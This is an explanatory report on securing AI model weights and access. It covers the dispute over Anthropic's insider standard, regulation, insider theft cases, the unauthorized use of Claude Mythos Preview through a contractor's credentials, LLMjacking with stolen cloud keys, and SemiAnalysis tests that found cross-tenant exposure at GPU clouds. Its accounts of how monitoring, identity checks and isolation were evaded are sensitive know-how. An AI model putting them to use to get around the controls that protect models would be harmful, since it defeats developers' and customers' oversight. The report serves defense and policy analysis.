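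### What each side conceded

The critic estimated that Karnofsky's reading would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders. The critic and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those outside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

The critic pointed out that the policy referred to people with access to "systems that process model weights", a much wider group. Someone who maintains a server may have access to the machine but no permission to access the weights on it. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking colleagues, he was not sure why Anthropic had worded the definition that way.

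This put many of the hosts' staff back within the standard. On Karnofsky's reading, a data center manager with no authorization to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would have to be highly protected against that manager. Karnofsky accepted this and said his impression was that Anthropic had that protection. He added that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also clarified that Anthropic would still regard a theft of the weights by an attacker outside the standard as a security incident.

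The critic conceded that he was only about 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading of the policy. He accepted that permission to access weights differs from permission to move them to another machine. He allowed that the excluded people at hosts might number in the tens, though he thought this would help little if they included the top executives with the strongest motives.

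By the end, the participants disagreed mostly about a factual question, whether a host's staff could get the weights out of machines they could physically reach. The critic thought they probably could. Karnofsky guessed it would be quite difficult but was not confident. Another participant argued that AWS's hardware gives its operators no means of access. Hardware isolation might settle the question if it worked as intended. But nobody in the exchange gave evidence about the machines that run Claude, and Clinton had said he could not discuss them.

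### What replaced the standard in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Before then, it had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer lists the attackers those protections should stop, defines an insider, or includes a clause on third-party environments.

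Karnofsky had said he would argue for a clarification in the next version. He had also concluded from the dispute that so much detail was probably a bad idea, and the rewritten policy is closer to that view. Anthropic explains in the policy that specific lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. The change removes the contradiction the critic found, but it leaves outsiders without a clear statement of whether the protections should stop a host's executives.

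Anthropic now presents its stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. For AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of researchers, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also recommends controls on insiders with the highest access, including the developer's chief executive.

Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If hosts that train their own models, such as Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, joined one, developers would no longer have to defend against them under Anthropic's recommendations, even though these hosts would still have the same physical access and many of the same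 commercial motives.

The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections and has an appendix on weight security. According to the report, the risk that individuals or small groups will use Anthropic's models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons is very low but not negligible. That rating covers misuse in general, so it doesn't show how well any particular host protects the weights.

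The August report is more recent, but its coverage ends on July 15 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), so it predates the autumn changes to Anthropic's hosting on AWS. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that Anthropic's own offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

According to the same commentary, Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable 5 differs in having broader filters to block dangerous requests. AWS offers Fable 5 on Bedrock, so its machines presumably hold the restricted model's weights too, which makes theft from a host more serious. In 2025 Anthropic had reasoned that theft by a few insiders would add little to the danger from weapons, but a single skilled group could do a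 great deal of damage with a stolen, unfiltered hacking model.

Outside scrutiny has improved somewhat. Anthropic can redact details about its partners from the public reports, but external reviewers can receive versions with few or no redactions. Anthropic must arrange an external review when a heavily redacted report covers models that pass its threshold for automated research, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must have expertise in testing AI models for dangerous behavior, but someone with that background may not be able to judge the security of a data center.

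### European and Californian rules

Companies' own frameworks have influenced regulation, and developers are now expected to address weight theft under two sets of rules. Developers can choose to follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been binding on large frontier developers since January 2026.

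| Rules | Insiders | Weights on a host's machines | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Protection against "basic" insiders only | Anthropic documents how the model meets the standard there | Annual review of procedure |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | No definition | No separate clause | Annual review of procedure; external review of some risk reports |
| EU code | Developers must plan for insider threats | Same measures wherever the weights are | Reports to the EU's AI Office |
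| SB 53 | Covers "internal or external parties" | No separate rule | Published framework, enforceable by the state |

Developers who sign the EU code must decide which attackers their security should stop, including both insiders and non-state outsiders. A commercial host would belong to one of these groups, so a developer could not exclude it by redefining "insider". The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights.

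Other measures in the code apply whoever the attacker is. Developers should run their models inside attested trusted execution environments, restrict physical access to data centers, and inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The developer is responsible for these measures and has to secure the host's cooperation by contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not commit them to protect Claude.

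SB 53 is broader in its wording and less demanding. It requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties, but lets the developer choose the level of protection. A developer that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a dispute like the one in 2025 could now go to court if the disputed promise were in that framework. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law.

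The two sets of rules also differ on what a developer must report. Under the EU code, a developer that learns of a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, must send the AI Office an initial report within five days. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If a host secretly copied a model to improve its own, the theft would probably not meet that condition.

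## Insiders who abused privileged access: Google, Opexus and Coinbase

The dispute over Anthropic's standard was about what people with authorized access might do. In three recent cases, such people abused their access. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied the company's designs for AI data centers. Twin brothers at Opexus, which hosts data for US government agencies, deleted about 96 databases after the company fired them. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed its support staff to hand over customers' records.

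### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. Google uses these data centers for its own Gemini models and leases part of them to other companies, so it was both a model owner and a host. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), some of the software he developed was for Google's cloud customers. His job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models that ran on them. The charges concern only the hardware and software, not model weights or customers' data.

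The indictment describes extensive safeguards at Google. The company restricted sensitive files to employees whose work related to them and logged file transfers out of its network. It compared employees' badge records with the locations of their logins and automatically limited network access for staff traveling to China. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement.

Between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese startup had offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential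 AI Technology*.

Google caught Ding uploading more files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Google did not revoke his network access. He had not mentioned the earlier files. Prosecutors say he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, which was after he signed the statement.

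Three weeks after the interview, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the oldest of which was 19 months old. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, but nobody had recognized it as theft. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China, which made it look as though he was at the office.

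At the trial, Ding's lawyers disputed that Google had taken the reasonable measures to protect its secrets that trade-secret law requires. They argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labeled confidential documents inconsistently. They added that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The jury took three hours to convict him on all counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

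In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires a link to a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

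The theft counts stood, each carrying a maximum sentence of 10 years. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

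### The dismissed brothers at Opexus

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter went to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to federal charges over data breaches at the State Department and a cosmetics company. They later got jobs as engineers at Opexus, according to Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025). Opexus supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. Like a model owner that rents machines, those agencies relied on staff they had not hired and could not dismiss.

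The brothers began abusing their access before they lost their jobs. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. Opexus maintained the complaints portal. Sohaib found the password in the agency's database and gave it to Muneeb, and it was later used to access the person's email account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Prosecutors also allege that Muneeb moved about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled.

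Opexus discovered Sohaib's criminal record and fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18. The company probably had not yet noticed the password theft, since it dismissed them over the old conviction. The brothers could still reach its systems after the meeting, and over several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information. They also tried to destroy the evidence. However, they had left the meeting's recording running, and it captured what they did next, as indicated by the title of Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026).

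Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal firearm possession and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison, and his sentencing was scheduled for September, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing in the brothers' case for December 16, 2026.

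The agencies had some outside assurance about Opexus because it was certified by FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, which requires contractors to have policies for screening staff. The Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on OPEXUS Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* asks how the company still missed the convictions. Opexus says both men underwent background checks but that it should have looked further. SC Media reports that Opexus has since extended its standard checks to 10 years. A 10-year check would have caught the brothers, whom Opexus hired in 2023 and 2024, but it could still miss a conviction one or two years older.

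Opexus also admitted that it had handled the dismissals badly. According to *Government Contractor Opexus Hit with Class Action Lawsuit Over February 2025 Data Breach*, a proposed class action accuses the company of lacking basic screening and reasonable security. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In a May 2025 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Coinbase said that an unknown person had emailed it on May 11, claiming to have customers' information and internal documents and demanding money to keep them private. The company concluded that the sender had paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect the information. News reports in June traced at least part of the leak to staff in India who worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company.

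Coinbase's support staff needed to see customers' records to answer their questions. The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, partial Social Security numbers, account balances and transaction histories. It did not include passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, and the support staff could not move customers' money. However, a criminal who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions can pose convincingly as Coinbase and persuade the customer to send the money. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money this way.

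Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people and began on December 26, 2024, four and a half months before the email. In the months before the email, Coinbase's monitoring had caught individual staff members opening records without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after the email arrived.

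Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the extortionist demanded and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to an arrest and conviction. It estimated that repairs and reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in Hyderabad, India, had arrested a former support agent. Customers have sued the company.

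| | Ding at Google | The Akhters at Opexus | Support staff at Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access held | Confidential files on AI data centers, authorized for his job | Government databases and systems, still reachable after dismissal | Customer records, authorized for support work |
| Taken or destroyed | More than 1,000 files | About 96 databases deleted; one password stolen, and allegedly about 5,400 sets of login details | Personal data of 69,461 people |
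| Time unnoticed | 19 months from the first upload | Probably at least 17 days for the password theft; the deletions took several hours | Four and a half months, though Coinbase caught some individuals earlier |
| What revealed it | A public pitch to investors, then a search of old logs | The deletions themselves; a meeting recording captured the brothers | An extortion email |
| Cost | More than $189,000 in restitution | No official figure | Estimated $180–400 million |
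| Legal outcome | Seven theft convictions, under a year in prison, appeal pending; espionage counts overturned | One guilty plea, one jury conviction | One arrest announced; customer lawsuits |

### What ordinary controls could have done

The Opexus deletions were the easiest to prevent. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that American employers often deactivate workers' logins before telling them they are fired. If Opexus had done this for both brothers, they would have had to break in from outside.

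Removing access quickly would have helped much less in the other two cases. Google made a mistake in waiting three weeks after it first questioned Ding to remove his access, but most of the files had left its network months before. Coinbase fired support staff when it caught them, but they might already have passed on the records. A model owner may also never learn that its host has dismissed an engineer. It can require the host to report dismissals, but permissions that expire automatically, such as those Anthropic described for its own employees, are safer because nobody has to remember to revoke them.

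Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Opexus could have required a second person to approve the deletion of a database and put different administrators in charge of the backups. The second person would have to be independent, though. Muneeb got a password from his brother, so a rule that any two engineers must agree would not have stopped them. A host's employees could also approve one another's requests, so the model owner has a reason to keep one of the approvals for itself.

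This control does not suit design documents very well, because engineers read hundreds of them for their work and a company that required approval for each one would hardly function. Model weights are easier to protect because very few people need to copy a complete model. Coinbase's records fall somewhere in between. The company could have let an agent open a customer's record only while that customer had an open request, which would have slowed the collection of data without stopping it.

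The clearest vetting failure was at Opexus, where the brothers' convictions were public record. Vetting would probably not have stopped Ding. No earlier offense appears in the charges or reports, and the job offer from China came three years after Google hired him. Background checks at hiring also do little to prevent bribery, since an honest applicant may become willing to take a bribe after a year of low pay. Employers can repeat the checks and ask about outside work, but Ding did not tell Google about his, even though his contract prohibited conflicting employment.

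The briber at Coinbase recruited several people whose routine work gave them access to the data, and did not need a senior engineer. AI companies and their hosts also depend on outside staff. Microsoft, for example, has used supervised engineers abroad to maintain some US government systems, and the unauthorized users of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, got in through a contractor. The Coinbase case supports Karnofsky's view that contractors with authorized access belong in the same category as employees. But it also makes it harder to justify excluding that whole category from a security standard, because an outside criminal can bribe an insider to carry out the attack.

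### What the known cases leave out

These three cases are a poor basis for estimating the risk to weights, because the public knows about them only because somebody noticed the harm and the victim or the authorities disclosed it. Thefts that nobody discovered are missing, as are those that a company discovered and settled quietly. This selection bias is severe because each case came to light through something a careful thief would avoid: Ding advertised his plans at a public conference, the Akhters destroyed data that other people were using, and the Coinbase extortionist wrote to the victim.

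The public record doesn't show how many similar thefts went undetected. If four other engineers had copied the same files as Ding but had not looked for investors in public, Google might never have found them, since it had questioned Ding about his December uploads and still left his access in place. The 19-month figure is also not a good estimate of how long such thefts usually stay hidden, because the average excludes a theft that is still undiscovered after five years.

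Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He was explaining why it did not prove collusion with China's government. But the theft went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, which should worry model owners because a well-organized one might go undetected for much longer.

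On the other hand, none of the three cases involved copying frontier weights, and a theft of weights might be easier to detect. Terabytes of weights are much less likely than a thousand design files to go unnoticed in an engineer's normal traffic. Fewer people also have a reason to access the weights, so unusual access should stand out more.

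## Use without theft: the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

An intruder can use a model without secretly copying terabytes of weights. In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum reportedly spent two weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release. They got in with a contractor's login, and nobody has reported that they took the weights.

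Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited it to selected companies because of its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web. About 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, were to use it to strengthen their security before a wider release. Mozilla, for example, found and patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help.

### What Bloomberg reported and what Anthropic confirmed

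Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on April 21, relying on one unnamed person and on documents. The group had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group was not using the model for cybersecurity purposes.

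One member of the forum reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. If the contractor's account was never meant to have access to Mythos, the system checked that the user was a contractor but not that the contractor was allowed to use this model.

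Anthropic confirmed much less. A spokesperson said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". When the investigation had barely begun, the company said it had no evidence that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* points out that Anthropic did not confirm how broad the access was or how long it lasted. Anthropic does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so two weeks is the minimum length of that access.

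The articles describe people using the model, although the word "leaked" in some headlines suggests that the weights got out. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* repeats Bloomberg's claim that the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models. Anthropic has not confirmed this claim, which could mean only that the group was able to use those models too.

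It is also unclear whether Anthropic noticed the group before journalists asked about it. Anthropic would probably have cut the intruders off if it had known about them, so its monitoring and the contractor's apparently missed them for two weeks. A careful intruder would have avoided giving a journalist a demonstration, as the group did, or pitching to investors, as Linwei Ding did.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. That is a fair point about limited releases in general, but the access reportedly came through a contractor working for Anthropic, not through any of those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have had access, but his only evidence was the ease of this break-in.

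### Why encrypting the weights would not have helped

The group could still have used the model even if Anthropic had encrypted the Mythos weights and released the key only to a server that passed attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what code is running. The server would have been running the approved code, so it would have received the key and decrypted the weights. It would then have answered the group's prompts, because attestation doesn't check who is using the model.

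The owner has to rely on identity checks instead, which also have limits. A password or an access key proves only that the user has it. A physical security key is much harder to steal, but a contractor who wants to share access can log in and let friends use the session. Anthropic could make such sharing harder by restricting each account to one managed computer and the models its holder needs.

Usage monitoring might catch what the login check misses. Filters that look for dangerous requests would probably have missed this group if it really did avoid hacking. Several people sharing an account, or work unrelated to an evaluation, would have been more useful signs. Evaluators are hard to monitor, though, because their job is to send many strange and hostile prompts. People familiar with the matter linked the activity to an external development platform rather than Anthropic's main service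 for developers, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*. If they were right, monitoring of the main service may not have covered this activity.

Revoking the login ends the misuse once someone notices it, but the owner cannot take back the answers the model has already given. Two weeks with a model like Mythos would be long enough to collect a list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which would remain useful to an attacker until someone fixed them.

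### Stolen cloud accounts

Criminals exploit the same weakness for profit. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026) describes attackers who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The findings come from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, which handled cases in finance, retail, technology and transportation.

The bills grow quickly. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second.

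Much of this access goes to other criminals. One service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and passed almost $1 million in costs to a victim company. Covering those costs would have taken roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions, but because the victim bore them, the service could sell access far below cost and still make a profit.

These figures describe the worst moments of cases serious enough for a company to call in Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to the typical theft. The large cases were comparatively easy to notice because the victim received a bill. Nobody has reported that the Mythos group ran up a bill, and an evaluator's account may not be charged by use.

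The attackers often started with valid credentials, some of which the victims had left in public code repositories on GitHub. Attackers can also steal credentials from a supplier. In August 2025 hackers took login tokens from Salesloft, whose chatbot connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to search those customers' data for more credentials, including AWS access keys.

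In several of Google's cases, the victim had never activated the AI service that the attackers used. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident. It also recommends spending caps, quotas for each model, keys that work only for certain models, and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody is watching, but it would do little against a patient user like the Mythos group, whose requests might fit within an ordinary quota.

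Suspending an account is also a less precise remedy here than it was for Mythos, because the account belongs to the victim. The attackers may have other accounts too. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud while checking the billing page to see the victim's charges.

### Who can see the misuse

The customer, the host and the model owner each see different signs of misuse. The customer knows which of its employees should be using the model, but it may not learn about an intruder until the bill arrives.

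If the host runs inference, as AWS does on Bedrock, it can see an account's login history and spending, and whether someone has just activated a new service. It may also be able to review prompts and answers. But activity on a hijacked account can look like a legitimate customer's AI project growing quickly. The host also has mixed incentives, because it collects money for the fraudulent use unless it cancels the charges.

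The model owner may see none of this, even though it knows the most about what its model can do and which requests are dangerous. It also cannot then compare customers across clouds. A gang that moved from a stolen Amazon account to a stolen Google account might look like two unrelated problems, each visible to only one host.

When the owner runs the service on rented machines, it receives the requests itself and can look for the same behavior across all its customers. The host still controls the machines and may know more about the customer's cloud account, for example that an unfamiliar administrator created the access key an hour earlier. Neither arrangement gives one company all the evidence, so contracts need to specify what the host and the owner will tell each other and how quickly. The Mythos case also involves a contractor, whose own systems may hold the best evidence.

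Customers' privacy limits what any of these companies can check. A hospital or a bank has good reason to keep outsiders from reading its prompts, and many businesses want zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after replying. An investigator who learns of an intrusion two weeks later would therefore have no record of what the intruder asked. AWS keeps suspicious traffic for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but this helps only if the automated checks flagged the intruder's requests.

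Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The difficulty with any such system is that software has to recognize misuse as it happens, because nobody can read the conversation later. Providers can keep less sensitive records, such as which account sent each request, when and from where. Those records alone would show 500,000 requests in eight hours, and might show several people sharing one contractor's login.

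### Grading access by risk

An owner can also limit the harm in advance by giving each outsider only as much access as the work requires. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a way to do this for outside evaluators. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, with funding from Google. It draws on 39 experts and three workshops held in late 2025.

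Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and may let them fine-tune it. White-box access includes the weights themselves. More access allows better tests, and developers who sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, including to versions of a model without its safeguards where appropriate.

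Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each type of threat. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but is not the main route, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table shows part of their matrix.

| Type of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Weaponization | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
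|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Sending prompts carries a medium risk of theft because it makes distillation possible, but it is still among the safest types of access overall. Two incidents show why the type of access matters. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where Meta could not recall them. By contrast, the Mythos group could reportedly only use the model, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

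The ratings leave out how capable the model is. Prompting Mythos Preview and prompting a weak chatbot fall in the same row, although Mythos Preview could do far more damage if misused. An owner would need to grade its models as well as the access, and reserve its strictest identity checks for the most dangerous models, even when outsiders have no access to the weights. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect them to change with context.

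They also divide responsibility for the safeguards. The developer should provide multi-factor authentication, physical security keys and credentials that expire automatically. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for monitoring unusual activity, closing accounts when people leave and reporting breaches. The evaluator should also pass a security assessment before it gets access. Several of these measures are directly relevant to the Mythos case, but expiring credentials would have helped least, since the group got in on the first day and the contractor was still employed.

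The framework covers evaluators and independent researchers, not hosts, but its row on computing infrastructure comes closest to a host's position. Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They rate its contribution to model theft as medium, citing attacks that infer secrets from the hardware's behavior. That rating would be too low for a host that can read a server's memory, because such a host would effectively have access to the model's internals as well. While a model owner can close an evaluator's account in minutes, it can revoke a host's access only by moving the model to other machines.

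## Isolation between cloud customers: the 2026 test of 25 AI clouds

Most clouds serve many customers from the same buildings, networks and sometimes servers, so a model owner that moves to another host usually shares these with new customers. The host has to isolate customers from one another. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells ratings of AI clouds, tested how well 25 providers did this. It could often see other customers' data, and in one case it could run its own code inside another customer's account.

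### The layers between two tenants

The weakest common barrier is the container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. All containers on a server share one operating system. A program that escapes its container may gain root access (full administrator rights) and can then read the files and memory of every other container on the server.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own operating system, and a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines. Many clouds run containers inside virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes a container is still confined to one customer's virtual machine.

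Customers on separate servers may still share other equipment. The host has to divide both the frontend network, which leads to the internet, and the backend network, which links the servers to one another, between customers. Storage systems need rules about which customer can open which volume. The host also has management interfaces, including a small separate computer in each server for restarting or repairing it remotely, and dashboards that show how busy the machines are. Many AI clouds use Kubernetes, a system that assigns containers to servers, and its administrative software can control every server in the cluster.

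The software that enforces these boundaries needs more privileges than the tenants it separates. For example, Nvidia's tool for connecting containers to GPUs runs partly as root on the machine outside the container. If a tenant tricks the tool into running their code, that code runs with the same privileges. This can give someone with an ordinary paid account much of the host's access to a server, including any weights in its memory.

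### How SemiAnalysis ran the test

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive tests on 32 clusters. "Neoclouds" are companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, and their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The providers gave SemiAnalysis the clusters so that it could rate them.

The testers started with a customer's normal access and looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some more than three years old. They mostly checked whether each provider had installed the fixes and set up its systems properly. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design that they could not see with customer access.

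| Layer | Example of a failure | What it gave the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Providers had not fixed a flaw that Nvidia patched in 2025 | Root access outside the container, though still inside a virtual machine |
| Backend network | A provider had divided the network incorrectly | A view of 80 machines, though the provider had assigned the testers only four |
| Storage | Servers did not properly enforce the rules on who could open a volume | Information about other tenants |
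| Management | A provider had left the network for remote repairs open to tenants | Information about other tenants |
| Monitoring | A dashboard used a login that could read every customer's records | Logs and usage figures for all tenants |
| Kubernetes | Tenants shared servers running software more than two years out of date | The ability to run code in another tenant's account |

### Whose data was exposed

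The exposed customers included banks, telecommunications companies, universities, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The monitoring failure exposed the agency. Each customer's dashboard displayed only that customer's machines, but the login behind it also gave access to data on every other customer's machines. The testers could see how heavily other customers used their GPUs, the names of their projects, and how many requests their AI models were answering.

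Most of this was metadata, meaning information about the customers' systems rather than the contents of their files. Nanos and colleagues do not report reaching anyone's secret weights. A thief could still use metadata to learn which machines were serving a valuable model.

The Kubernetes case was much worse. The testers found three possible ways to run code in another tenant's account and demonstrated one in an afternoon, using a second account that the provider set up for them. One real tenant on the same machines sold access to openly available AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and altered the answers. Some of those users would have been running AI coding agents, which might have carried out malicious instructions hidden in an altered answer.

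The weights of those models were public, but if a host had put a secret model on the same machines, an attacker running code there might have been able to copy it.

The provider had separated its customers with software from vCluster. The company's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) confirms the findings and explains the mistake. The provider had given each customer its own control plane, so each appeared to have a separate cluster, but their containers still ran on the same servers. vCluster recommends that arrangement only for teams within one company. Cloud customers who don't trust one another need separate servers or virtual machines, on separate networks.

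### Disclosure and repair

Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found and gave each one 90 days to fix it before publishing. No deadline expired. The provider that exposed the intelligence agency's data fixed the problem within a week, and the testers checked the fix. The provider in the Kubernetes case took a few months and needed several reminders. In some other cases, SemiAnalysis had only the provider's written assurance that it had fixed the problem.

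Some providers ignored the reports, responded slowly or were confrontational. SemiAnalysis then told their investors and their current and prospective customers, and says this worked in every case. One provider, tested in November 2025, objected to a published sentence about other customers' machines being visible. Its marketing department twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the sentence, arguing that the wording could damage the brand and that the provider's engineers had fixed the fault by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence.

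Few of the companies seem well placed to find such faults themselves. Only a handful had an automated system for tracking newly published flaws, and the rest mostly installed fixes once a month or less. That is slow when a tester using AI models can build a working attack on a known flaw in an afternoon. SemiAnalysis knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious vulnerabilities in their clouds.

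### What the test can't tell a model owner

The article names few of the providers and does not give the number that failed each check, so readers can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether any of the serious faults were at a company that holds frontier weights. Azure, one of those named, hosts both OpenAI's models and Claude. It passed the checks on its container software but was running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum. The outdated driver is a known weakness, but SemiAnalysis does not claim to have broken into anything through it.

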